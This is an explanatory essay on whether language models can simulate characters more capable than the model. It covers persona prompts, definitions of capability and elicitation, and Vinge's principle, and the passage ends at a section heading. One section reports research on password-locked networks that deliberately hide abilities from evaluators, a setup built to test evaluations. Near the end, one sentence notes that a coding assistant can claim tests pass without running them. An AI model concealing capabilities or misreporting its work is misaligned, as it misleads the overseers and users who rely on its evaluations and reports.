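# Whether language models can simulate characters more capable than the model itself

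## Language models, the characters they voice, and the question

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the first half of a letter, a short story or an exam paper, it produces a plausible second half. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so the continuation usually reads like somebody's words, and the user has considerable influence over whose. The user can describe a tax lawyer, a medieval monk or an artificial intelligence far cleverer than any human, and the model will write as that character. People have argued over whether a character like that AI can do anything the model itself cannot since about 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, which voiced characters well enough to make the question worth asking.

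The simplest version of the puzzle comes from a GPT-3 user who asked the model a question and got a wrong answer. The user then told it to simulate a "supersmart version of itself", and it answered correctly on the first try. The user commented that this works "for some reason". The pseudonymous writer janus retold the story in 2022 as an example of getting a text predictor to behave like an oracle.

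The same GPT-3 network, with the same stored knowledge, produced both answers, and only the text it was given had changed. To see how that change could affect the answer, and how far to trust a single anecdote, readers need to know roughly how these programs produce text.

### How a language model produces text

The program first splits its input into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. It then feeds the tokens to a neural network, which can be treated here as a very long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, uses the tokens so far to calculate how likely each token on the list is to come next. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained network gives most of the probability to "Paris" and divides the rest among "a", "known", "not" and thousands of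 other tokens.

Language models are trained to predict the next token in existing text. The developers run the network over a passage and adjust its weights slightly to raise the probability it gives to each token that actually came next. The penalty at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the actual token. The penalty is 0 when $p$ is 1, 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5, and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01.

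This penalty is lowest on average when the network's probabilities match the real frequencies in the text. Suppose that seven in ten people who write an answer to a riddle make the same mistake. The best predictor of that text puts 70% on the mistake, and a network that put nearly everything on the correct answer would incur a large penalty. Training therefore favors true answers only to the extent that people write them. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, describe what training approximates as, in great generality, "how humans write".

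To generate text, the program picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the lengthened text. This is sampling. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 forward passes, and every pass after the first has some of the network's own output among its input. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the picking is. If the network gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the program picks that token with probability

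$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the program uses those probabilities unchanged at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$ they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at $T = 2$ about 47%, 33% and 19%. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 100%.

At ordinary temperatures, one prompt can yield a good answer on the first draw and nonsense on the second. *To what extent is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* (TurnTrout, 2020) collects transcripts from users who saw this happen. One contributor wrote a scene in which a parent tells a son that all blargs are schminky but not all schminkies are blarg. In GPT-3's continuation, the son asked for the difference, and the parent defined a blarg as a hairy man with a big nose and a liking for pink underwear, and a schminky as an ugly person with no sense of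 fashion or hygiene. Read charitably, the definitions fit the logic. The contributor then drew several more continuations, got nonsense, and concluded that GPT-3 could do the logic but "thinks it's supposed to act like a dumb human".

That may be so, but the first output may also just have been lucky. Early users often kept only the good outputs. *Collection of GPT-3 results* (Kaj_Sotala, 2020) gathered dozens of impressive ones, and a commenter there, Sammy Martin, explained that he had pressed a "redo" button whenever GPT-3 dodged a question or replied with nonsense. The supersmart anecdote has the same weakness, because without many samples from each prompt, nobody can tell whether a better answer came from a better character or from luck.

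### Base models and assistants

A network that has had only this training is a base model, as GPT-3 was when OpenAI first offered it. *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* explains that the model only predicts what comes next after a given text, so the experimenter began every session with a prepared list of questions and answers, the first about life expectancy in the United States. The list made it likely that the model would follow a new question with an answer. Without it, the model might follow a question with an answer, more questions (as on an exam paper), or the rest of a story in which someone had asked the question.

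Post-training uses examples or reinforcement learning to turn a base model into an assistant or an agent. In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs are scored, and the developers adjust its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an early example in InstructGPT, a new version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained by rewarding good answers and punishing bad ones, based on human feedback. An older version, prompted with "Here is the answer to the question of whether God exists", had produced a fine imitation of an average Facebook comment on theology. According to the essay, the training made InstructGPT efficient, to-the-point and boring.

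Most people now meet language models only after post-training, as an assistant with a steady manner and often a name. That assistant is also a character, the one the model writes as by default. A persona prompt is an instruction or context that specifies another character for the model to write as. Unlike post-training, it doesn't change the model's weights, which is why the supersmart story is puzzling.

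### The simulator and its characters

janus's answer to the puzzle starts from a comparison with physics. The laws of physics govern a student sitting a chemistry exam, and they equally govern the student at the next desk. If one fails and the other passes, nobody concludes that the laws of physics are bad at chemistry and then good at it. Passing and failing belong to the students. A language model, on this view, is a simulator: a general rule for continuing text, as distinct from anyone who speaks in that text. The speakers, which janus calls simulacra and which plainer English can call characters, are what unfolds when the rule runs from a particular starting point. One rule can carry a genius and a fool, in the same scene if the story has room for both.

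Something very like this happened in one of the transcripts in TurnTrout's thread. The contributor was using AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, and had set up a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, introduced as a very smart man who answers clearly and correctly. How many cookies are there on three plates with one cookie each? Eight, replied Hawking. GPT-3 then went on to write the human player's next line as well, and in that line the player apologised, disagreed and gave the answer as three. Hawking concurred. Was GPT-3 wrong about the cookies? The question has no good answer until one settles which speaker it refers to, since a single network put "eight" in one mouth and "three" in the other a moment later. (It was also the certified genius who got it wrong. A flattering description does not guarantee a good performance.)

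The physics comparison fails in one important way. The laws of physics contain no knowledge of chemistry, so whatever the student knows is in the student's own brain. A character in a text has no brain. Apart from what the prompt and conversation supply, everything it appears to know or work out comes from the network's weights and forward passes, which is why janus held that a character's skill cannot exceed the model's own power.

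The distinction between simulator and character requires only that repeated sampling extends a text and that the characters are part of that text. Some readers took the word "simulator" to mean something stronger, that the network predicts text by running an inner copy of the writer, or of the whole world, forward in time. Critics replied that nothing in the training requires this, and they have a point. For example, adding a column of figures is a better way to predict its total than simulating the accountant who wrote it.

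Given that distinction, there is a fairly simple account of how a persona prompt could improve an answer. Reynolds and McDonell point out that the model's output is not spread over the ways in which some one person would continue the prompt. It is spread over the ways in which any person could. For an ideal predictor one can write this as a sum over possible writers $w$:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_w P(w \mid \text{prompt}) \, P(\text{answer} \mid w, \text{prompt})$$

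The first factor is how likely it is that this writer produced the prompt, and the second is how likely this writer is to continue with that answer. Suppose, for illustration, that careful writers get a question right 90% of the time and careless ones 20%. If a bare question comes from a careful writer one time in four, the right answer has a probability of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 37.5%. If an added sentence makes a careful writer four times as likely as a careless one, that probability rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%. The sentence roughly doubles the chance of a right answer without changing the network's weights. The formula describes the probabilities a good predictor would reach, and a real network need not calculate this sum internally.

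Early users reached much the same idea by trial and error. FactorialCode, a commenter on Kaj_Sotala's list, guessed in July 2020 that GPT-3 was limited mainly by how faithfully it imitated its training text: by default it would write no more coherently than the average person, but text from smart people could get it to write smartly. TurnTrout likewise found that the simulated Hawking wasn't much use until he had been asked some unrelated physics questions. A prompt can also make the answers worse, and not only by leading the model to imitate stupid text. Another commenter, ESRogs, thought that a set of absurd answers somebody had published as GPT-3's failures were its attempts at jokes, because the questions read like the set-up to one.

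Naming a character can also specify a task concisely. Reynolds and McDonell suggest putting a moral question to Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand, since each name implies assumptions that would take paragraphs to spell out. They also suggest staging a lesson between a teacher and a student. They warn that a bare instruction to be thorough, explain simply and point out errors might lead to a comic dialogue in which the model's character objects to everything and grows more exasperated.

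They also tested one such prompt on translation from French, in which the English came after the words "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English". On the larger of two GPT-3 models, it scored 32.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Their rerun of OpenAI's own prompt without examples scored 18.7, but a bare layout with just the names of the two languages scored 33.3. Describing the translator as masterful may therefore have helped less than signaling that English came next.

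The sum over writers explains how an unchanged network could give a better answer to a better prompt. It doesn't settle what happens when the writer in the prompt is cleverer than anyone whose work is in the training data. The formula can include that writer, but a trained network may or may not be able to predict well what they would write.

### Three versions of the question

"Can a character be more capable than the model?" sounds like one question, but "the model" can stand for several things.

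"The model itself" may mean the usual assistant, the character that replies when the user hasn't asked for a particular one. The supersmart anecdote roughly fits this reading, although GPT-3 had no settled assistant at the time, only whatever voice a bare question produced. One can test this version of the question by asking the assistant and the character the same questions many times and comparing how many each gets right.

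"The model itself" may also mean a single forward pass. The question then compares what a character can work out over a long stretch of writing with what the network can work out in one pass. A character who talks for a page gets hundreds of passes, and the network can use the earlier text as scratch paper for the later text. Reynolds and McDonell observed that GPT-3 had trouble when it needed to do a lot of unwritten reasoning between one token and the next, and that prompting could partly get around this.

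The most ambitious version compares the character with everything anyone could get the network to do, with any prompt, at any length and over any number of attempts. People who hope or fear that asking for a superintelligence will produce one presumably have this version in mind. The three versions may have different answers.

Three limits might also hold a character back. The computing limit comes from what the network can compute while it produces the character's words. The training-text limit is supposed to come from the ability of the people who wrote the training data. The information limit comes from facts that nobody could find in the training data and the prompt or derive from them, such as next week's lottery numbers.

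## What it means for a language model to have a capability

Anyone who claims that a character is more or less capable than "the model" has to say which test score counts as the model's, because the score can change with the prompt. In a hypothetical example, a network answers 40% of questions correctly when the prompt describes a schoolchild. On the same test, it gets 60% as the default assistant, 66% as a distinguished expert, and 100% when the prompt contains the answers.

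### Three ways to keep score

Let $s(p)$ be the share of test questions the network gets right over many runs with prompt $p$. Everything else stays fixed, including the temperature, the maximum answer length, the number of attempts and any tools.

Performance under one prompt is simply $s(p)$. Average performance takes a stock of prompts, gives each a weight $\mu(p)$ for how often people use it, and adds up:

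$$\bar{s} = \sum_p \mu(p)\, s(p)$$

Best performance is the highest score that any prompt in some allowed set $A$ achieves:

$$s^* = \max_{p \in A} s(p)$$

If "the model" means the network under its default prompt, the claim that no character can exceed the model is false in the example, since the expert beats the assistant by six points. The claim also fails if "the model" means the network's average performance across prompts, because some prompt must beat the average unless all of them score the same. If we exclude the prompt with the answers, and 80% of users talk to the assistant and 10% to each of the other two characters, the average is 58.6%, well below the expert's score. If the schoolchild's share of use then grows from 10% to 50%, at the assistant's expense, the average falls to 50.6% even though the network has not changed.

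If capability means best performance, the claim is true by definition, because the expert prompt belongs to $A$ and its score cannot exceed $s^*$, the maximum over $A$. This argument does not depend on any facts about neural networks, and it does not show how large $s^*$ is. A user who has only used the assistant can infer that $s^*$ is at least 60%, but not whether it is 66% or 95%.

### What the prompt may supply

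If $A$ contains every possible text, then the prompt can contain a test's answer key, and any network that can copy has an $s^*$ of 100% on any test whose key fits in the prompt. The definition is useful only if it restricts what the prompt may supply.

A limit on the prompt's length can't exclude the answer key to a short test without also excluding most descriptions of an expert. The key to a hundred four-option questions is only a hundred letters long, about the length of a one-sentence persona. A length limit works better for long tests, because a sentence can't hold ten thousand answers. It can still hold a rule that works on a carelessly written test, such as "the longest option is usually correct".

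Another restriction is that the prompt's writer must not know the answers. This rules out pasting in an answer key but still allows prompts that give away nearly as much. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, consider the task of translating single words from French into English. Someone who hadn't seen the test could paste a French-English dictionary into the prompt, and the model would then only need to look words up. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* a capability when it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. A reasonable prompt could ask for a professional translator but couldn't include the dictionary.

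A rough test is to imagine giving the same prompt to a person who lacks the skill. Someone who knows no French can translate words with a dictionary, but telling them to imitate a professional translator doesn't help.

The definition should also require one prompt for the whole task. Otherwise an evaluator could keep four prompts, each of which tells the network always to choose a particular letter, and use whichever suits the question. A milder version of the trick is easier to miss. If the schoolchild gets ten questions right that the expert misses, out of a hundred, then picking the better character for each question gives 76%. The ten extra points come from whoever did the picking. (A program that picked without access to the answers would be a different matter, but then the program deserves some of the credit.)

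Even a single legitimate prompt can look better than it is if it was chosen as the top scorer among many. If a thousand prompts each have a true success rate of 60% and are tested on a hundred questions, with chance variation independent across prompts, the highest score will be around 75%. The evaluator therefore has to choose the prompt on one set of questions and score it on another.

These restrictions work best together. A single prompt should be used for the whole task, written without access to the answers, and scored on fresh questions, and it should not supply the skill itself. The last restriction is a matter of judgment. A chapter of a physics textbook supplies more than a reminder to check the units, but there is no obvious point between them at which the prompt, rather than the network, starts to supply the skill. With the answer key excluded from the prompt, $s^*$ in the example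 is at least 66%, and it may be higher under prompts that nobody has tried.

### Succeeding when it "tries"

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives a more general account of what is wrong with the answer key. It draws on a long philosophical debate about what it means to say that a person can do something.

They first define "the model" as the function from a list of tokens to a score for each possible next token. They treat the sampling rule, the prompt and any surrounding program as background conditions rather than parts of the model. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, and they would redraw it for elaborate scaffolds, counting a program that chains many calls together as a new model. Under that convention, a committee of characters can outscore each of its members without showing that a character has exceeded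 its model.

Next, they separate the query from the text that the network receives. The query might be the pair 23 and 34, and success means answering 57. A prompting strategy turns the pair into text, such as "What is 23 + 34?". They allow a strategy to be any function from queries to inputs, including one that writes the answer next to the question, so they need another way to exclude cheating.

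They then argue that an account of capability must meet three requirements. First, it must require reliable success. A program that ignores its input and picks every token at random has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof of a hard theorem, but nobody would say that it can prove theorems. Second, the account must separate competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the use of that ability on a given occasion. A connoisseur who can tell Ming vases from forgeries still has that skill in a room too dark to use it. Third, the account must exclude coincidental success. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct reply is not evidence that the model can add.

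Such coincidences occur in real evaluations. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Three crude rules largely explained its success, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples built to defeat those rules. They also cite a finding that GPT-4 had largely memorized a standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs, so the collection is a poor test of causal reasoning.

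The best-prompt definition corresponds to what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis: a model can do a task if there are some background conditions in which it does the task reliably. They think most practitioners work with this idea. It handles bad lighting and lucky strikes, but it counts the 57 prompt as a success. To fix this, they revise the analysis to say that a model can do a task if, in some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. They summarize this as the model succeeding if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and they don't attribute a will to the network.

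They propose changing the input in two ways to find out whether an output is directed at the task. If the question is "What is 23 + 34?", the answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The prompt that demands 57 fails the first check. A prompt that asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and happens to get 57, fails the second. The evaluator runs many queries under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that fail the checks, and measures how often the rest are right.

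This sorts the four invented prompts fairly well. For the answer key, one can change the numbers in a question and see whether the network still gives the listed answer. For the schoolchild, one can change the child's age from seven to fourteen. If the answer to the same sum changes, the network was imitating a child of the stated age, and the 40% shouldn't count against its arithmetic. The dictionary is harder to detect, because a network that looks words up will pass both checks. That case needs a more targeted change, such as a false entry that gives "teapot" for *chien*.

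The account also suggests a question about the expert's six-point lead. Harding and Sharadin think that worked examples in a prompt make the network more likely to attempt the task, whereas a request for written reasoning raises its chance of success once it attempts it. A persona prompt could do either. If only attempts succeed, then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

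Suppose the assistant attempts 90% of the questions and the expert character attempts 99%, and each gets two thirds of its attempts right. They score 60% and 66%. The expert has no skill that the assistant lacks, and scores higher only because it attempts more questions. The same scores could also arise if both attempted every question and the expert reasoned better, so we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

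### Objections to the conditional account

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their checks can't separate two abilities that always produce the same outputs. They also note that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, which leaves nothing for the second check to use. They add that because networks are opaque, several explanations may fit the same behavior, and deciding between them may require looking at the internal computation.

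Discarding outputs can also inflate a network's score. A network might add correctly two times in three and otherwise give a different wrong number for each rewording of the question. The wrong answers all fail the second check, so the evaluator discards them as non-attempts, mistaking unsteady skill for lack of trying, and the network gets a perfect score. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence weakens as the number of discarded outputs grows, and an evaluator who follows the protocol should publish that number.

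An older objection concerns cases where a subject would succeed if it tried, but can't try. Suppose training stops a network from ever attempting hate speech, whatever the prompt. It may still be true that the network would succeed if it tried, but it seems natural to say that training has removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin aren't sure that the claim about what would happen if it tried is definitely true or false in such a case. They offer an amendment from the philosophical literature, on which having an ability also requires that the attempt be practically available, and they suggest measuring availability by the probability the network assigns to such outputs.

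The amendment matters for unusual characters. A network might contain everything needed to write as a brilliant mathematician, yet give that character almost no probability after any prompt a person would think of. Under the amended account, the network's ability to do the mathematics is a matter of degree and depends partly on how hard people search for a way to elicit it.

### Whether only characters have capabilities

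janus's comparison with physics suggests a more radical position. If passing an exam belongs to the student and never to the laws of physics, then perhaps only characters have abilities, and to ask what the network itself can do is a category mistake.

The position is partly right. A network produces text only in some context, and every context favors some kinds of writer over others. No prompt draws out the network's knowledge without also drawing out some character, so the network has no score that is independent of the prompt.

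The network can still have abilities. People ascribe abilities to many things that have no character, and one of Harding and Sharadin's examples is that a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture. "This network can add" need only mean that some allowed prompts reliably lead it to produce correct sums, which is a fact about the weights. If we keep the expert prompt but switch to a much smaller network, the expert will probably get worse, and the unchanged prompt can't be the reason. janus also did not go as far as the radical position, and warned that laws and the things they govern play different roles in physics and in language models.

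Researchers can test a network without having any character answer. *XCOMPS* (2025), a multilingual test of conceptual knowledge, distinguishes between asking the network a question, comparing the probabilities it assigns to two nearly identical sentences, and examining its internal activity. Comparing probabilities requires no sampled reply, so it can reveal abilities that a conversation would miss. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models that can't reply in the format of a particular false-belief test, which asks what a person with mistaken information will think or do. Such a model may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative completions. *XCOMPS* also treats internal activity as a direct measure of competence, which seems too strong because a researcher may find information inside a network that the network doesn't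 use in its predictions.

### What a published score covers

Evaluators use "capability" in more than one way. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts Harding and Sharadin's definition and distinguishes having a capability from displaying it in a test. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. Under this second definition, adding a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert changes the protocol and therefore the system's capability, rather than revealing a capability it already had.

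The protocol-based definition works if evaluators state the protocol, including the prompt, the maximum answer length, the number of attempts, the tools and the scaffold. If the expert could write two pages of working and the assistant had to reply in one word, the six points may have nothing to do with expertise.

Comparisons between networks also need a policy on prompts. HELM, a framework that Liang and colleagues presented in 2022, held the prompting strategy fixed across models, on the grounds that prompts are a form of user behavior. Harding and Sharadin prefer to find the conditions that suit each network best, because identical conditions may handicap one more than another. HELM's policy makes sense for predicting what ordinary users will get, but it can't show whether some character outdoes a network's usual performance, because it doesn't include a search for such a character.

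### Why failures prove so little

janus argued in 2022 that no benchmark of a predictor's behavior is guaranteed, or even expected, to reach the upper limit of what it can do. A benchmark tries one way of asking out of an enormous number, and the predictor's training gave it no reason to answer correctly when a typical writer would have been wrong. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a similar complaint about OpenAI's published tests of GPT-3, and compared them to reporting an IQ of about 100 for a superintelligent alien who had taken the test blind drunk, in the middle of eight games of chess.

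The argument is strongest for base models. Many developers now use post-training to reward a network for correct answers, which are also what the benchmark scores. That should narrow the gap between the network's usual score and its best one, but it may not close it.

Success on a test is therefore stronger evidence about a capability than failure is. If a network succeeds reliably under one reasonable prompt, and the checks find no sign of coincidence, it has the ability. A failure shows only that this prompt didn't bring the ability out. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which defends the possibility of mental states in language models against some common arguments, notes that an isolated failure rarely rules out a capacity that other evidence supports.

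Many failures are better evidence than one that a model lacks an ability, but how much better depends on how rare the successful prompts are. If a fraction $f$ of prompts brings out the ability, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen prompts all fail is $(1-f)^n$. When one prompt in a thousand works, a hundred random prompts will all fail about 90% of the time, and it takes about three thousand to reduce that to 5%. If the only prompt that works contains one particular string of eight random letters, there are about 209 billion strings to try.

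Some untried prompt might bring out a hidden ability, which is a reason to want methods of testing for abilities that don't depend on guessing the prompt. But this possibility isn't evidence for or against any particular ability, because we could say the same of a network that can play grandmaster chess and of one that can't.

### Networks with a password

Greenblatt and colleagues tested one such method in 2024 by building networks that showed an ability only when the prompt included a password. They trained a fairly strong network to imitate a strong model's answers when the password was present and a much weaker model's answers when it was absent. For the programming tasks, the strong network was a coding model with about seven billion weights, and the weak model had about one billion.

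The password contains no information about programming, so it is a reasonable prompt in their sense, and it makes the network a much better programmer than it is by default. The researchers created this gap deliberately, so the result shows that such a gap can exist, but not that ordinary networks have one.

They then tried to recover the ability without the password by fine-tuning the network, or training it a little further. The tasks included 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 exercises in explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test. They measured correctness on problems they had kept out of training.

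On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 weren't much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. The code explanations never quite reached the level that the password gave. Demonstrations from one subject also tended to unlock others, even when each had its own password, but demonstrations from a subject that was never locked did little.

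Fine-tuning changes the weights, so strictly speaking it produces a new model. Harding and Sharadin accept this, but add that if very little training brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it. That evidence is very strong in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment, because one worked solution can't teach a network to program, and they knew the model had the skill because they had hidden it themselves.

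Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a less capable model, worked less well. The locked network did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below its own level with the password, no matter how many demonstrations it received. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this finding was relevant to Anthropic's safety evaluation of Claude 3, which had relied on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. A poor result after such training is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

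They also tried reinforcement learning without any demonstrations. In one version, they ran fifty rounds in which the locked network generated 640 solutions and was then trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code explanations, but less on mathematics, where the locked network imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. When they locked a network to emit tokens from a fixed random distribution, the method recovered none of the hidden performance.

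The experiment probably makes recovery look easier than it would be in practice. The researchers trained the hidden behavior directly, which may have made it easier to recover. In a small side experiment, networks locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as networks locked afterwards.

Both methods are hard to apply to characters more capable than any human. Nobody could write the good demonstrations, and human demonstrations would be the weak ones, as Llama 7B's were. Reinforcement learning needs the network to produce a superhuman answer at least occasionally, and it needs a person or system that can recognize one. If both methods fail to elicit such a character, the network may lack it, or the methods may just be unable to elicit it. A stronger argument that the network lacks it would have to start from what the network can compute.

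## The limit set by the network's own computation

janus outlined an argument of that kind in 2022 and called it the prediction orthogonality thesis. According to the thesis, a model trained to predict can simulate agents who pursue any goal with any degree of skill, "bounded above but not below by the model's power". The name comes from an older idea in AI safety, that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. janus added the assumption that such agents are predictable in principle, so a single predictor could voice all of them.

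To continue a blackmailer's letter well, a network has to work out which threats would frighten the victim, but this does not give it the blackmailer's goal of getting the money. The next page may be the victim's letter to the police, which the network has to continue just as well.

The network's computation sets no lower limit on a character's skill, because a good predictor also has to reproduce people's mistakes. Roger Dearnaley, in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ("FOOM" is slang for runaway self-improvement), expects that even an extremely large model would often produce a very accurate imitation of a very average person. Imitating a weak chess player can take more computation than playing well. To predict that a beginner will leave her queen undefended, the network has to notice the threat and also judge that she will miss it.

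The upper bound matters more for superhuman characters. The bound is true by definition if "power" means the best score that any allowed prompt can get from the network. A more informative version starts from the fact that a character's skill must have a source.

### The argument from computation

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The network computes every word that the character says.
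2. If the words show an ability, the network exercised that ability in computing them.
3. So the character has no ability that the network lacks.

The first premise is false in many real conversations. The prompt may contain half of the proof that the character finishes, or a program may send the character's sum to a calculator and paste the result into the text. The character's words then show more ability than the network has. We can repair the argument by counting only what the network contributed, or by comparing the character with the network and calculator together. The network's contribution still includes deciding when to use the calculator and what to enter.

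A network can also produce, by luck, a correct answer that it had no means of working out. This happens often with short answers, since random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average. But lucky answers aren't reliable, so they don't amount to an ability.

Memorized answers are a problem for the second premise. When a character recites Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, the network only has to remember mathematics that Euclid did. Such a character could seem brilliant as long as the user asked only about famous theorems. New problems are a better test, because the network can't recall a solution that nobody has written down.

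The premise requires only that the network have some computation that reliably turns problems of this kind into right answers. The network doesn't have to work the way the character claims to. A character may explain that she sees numbers as colors while the network does something entirely different.

With these repairs, the argument seems sound. Its conclusion is modest, because it doesn't imply that the usual assistant can do whatever the genius can.

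### Portraying an ability and exercising it

Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a prodigy multiplies two 20-digit numbers at a glance. One number starts with 48 and ends in 27, and the other starts with 73 and ends in 64. The network can easily write the prodigy's bored expression, her instant reply and the audience's gasps.

It can also make her answer look right. The product must have 40 digits and start with 35 or 36, because 48 × 73 is 3,504 and 49 × 74 is 3,626. It must end in 28, because 27 × 64 is 1,728. That leaves 36 digits in the middle. If the network can't compute them and picks them at random, it has one chance in $10^{36}$ of getting them all right.

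A story can portray an ability that the network didn't exercise in writing it. Readers can check for this by trying to use the character's words outside the story. A valid proof would still be valid if a reader copied it into a mathematics journal, but if the story only mentions that the heroine found a proof, the reader has nothing to copy.

Films often present characters as brilliant without having them do much that is intelligent. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complains that Hollywood will give a supposedly brilliant character only a British accent and a fancy vocabulary. One example is Ultron, an AI in an Avengers film, which tries to exterminate life on Earth by using rockets to lift a city and then dropping it like a meteor. The page reports that when GPT-4o was asked whether Ultron had more effective options,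 it promptly listed many, including an engineered virus.

If a user had asked GPT-4o to write Ultron's next speech, the model might well have kept the rockets, because that is how Ultron thinks in the film. A fictional superintelligence can therefore be less capable than the network that writes its lines.

### Novelists and characters cleverer than they are

Many novelists have written detectives who seem cleverer than their authors, which looks like a counterexample to the argument from computation, but Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, found a limit. He had wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or write about them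 as children or in disguise. *Vinge's Law*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes his account.

If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalizes this to all domains too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle doesn't cover simple games like tic-tac-toe, where a superintelligence could do no better than a careful child.

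You can predict that Deep Blue will win without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, a poor chess player can write a convincing chess genius by reporting that she won in 31 moves and leaving out the moves. This is enough to portray her skill, but the author would also need to find the moves to play as well as she does.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* presents a thought experiment suggesting that a language model can't get around the principle by spreading probability over many predictions instead of committing to one. Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue and estimate how likely it is to make each legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which is best, you can give each of them 5%, and your estimates will be well calibrated. Now imagine another player, RandomBlue, that draws its moves at random from your estimates. On any given turn, you have the same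 expectations about RandomBlue's move as about Deep Blue's, yet you expect only Deep Blue to beat you.

A language model writing a character smarter than itself is in much the same position as RandomBlue. Sampling from the best probabilities it can calculate can still produce poor play. If it gave 90% probability to Deep Blue's actual move on every turn, its character would match all of Deep Blue's moves in a 40-move game only about 1.5% of the time.

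A lower temperature would fix that case, because always choosing the most likely move would reproduce Deep Blue's game exactly. But a network that predicts this well can already play like Deep Blue. When a network ranks the wrong move first, lowering the temperature only makes it choose that move more often.

RandomBlue also suggests how to treat a surprising remark from a simulated genius. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, its search has probably found something you missed, but when RandomBlue makes one, it has probably drawn a bad move. Likewise, if the network gave the genius's remark a low probability, a bad draw is a more natural explanation than insight.

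### The author's advantages

Good novelists can still make a character seem smarter than the author. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who also writes fiction, wrote a guide to intelligent characters, and Arbital summarizes three tricks from it. An author can plant useful resources in earlier chapters, choose only puzzles that the character can solve, and declare that an idea works when it only sounds good. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven also observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months.

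Time is the one advantage that still helps when the problem is real. In *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are*, the podcast Writing Excuses gave listeners an exercise that shows this. They were to solve a character's problem off the top of their heads, spend a week thinking and researching, and then review all the solutions they had collected. The extra week would help just as much with a real problem.

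A novelist whose prodigy answers a problem at once can stop typing and spend a week on it, or pick up a calculator. A model that goes straight into the scene has to find the answer at once, as the character does. To get the novelist's advantage, the model has to work on the problem before the scene begins, perhaps in notes that the reader never sees.

A novelist can use hindsight to solve a character's problem. If the heroine is locked in a cellar in chapter twelve, the novelist can go back and put a lockpick in her boot in chapter two. This is harder for a model because it can't change earlier text while writing straight through, although it can plan ahead or write a second draft. The method doesn't carry over to real problems, because neither a novelist nor a model can change a real patient's blood test results to fit a diagnosis.

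An author who controls the plot can work backwards from the answer. For example, the author can multiply 7,919 by 104,729 and then write a scene in which the heroine looks at 829,348,951 and names its two prime factors. The heroine appears to have done something much harder than the multiplication the author did. A model can use the same trick if it does the multiplication before it writes the scene. The trick doesn't work if the user supplies the number to be factored.

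A model can easily write that a character succeeded, but outside fiction this is of little use if the work hasn't been done. In a story, the next sentence can always report that the reactor is working again. A coding assistant can likewise write "all the tests now pass" without having run them, but the program may still be broken.

Yudkowsky thinks these tricks permit only a limited violation of Vinge's rule, and warns that "You cannot get something for nothing". The fictional genius doesn't refute the argument from computation, because her author did all the work that went into her lines, slowly and on an easier problem than the one she seems to face.

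### How high the limit is

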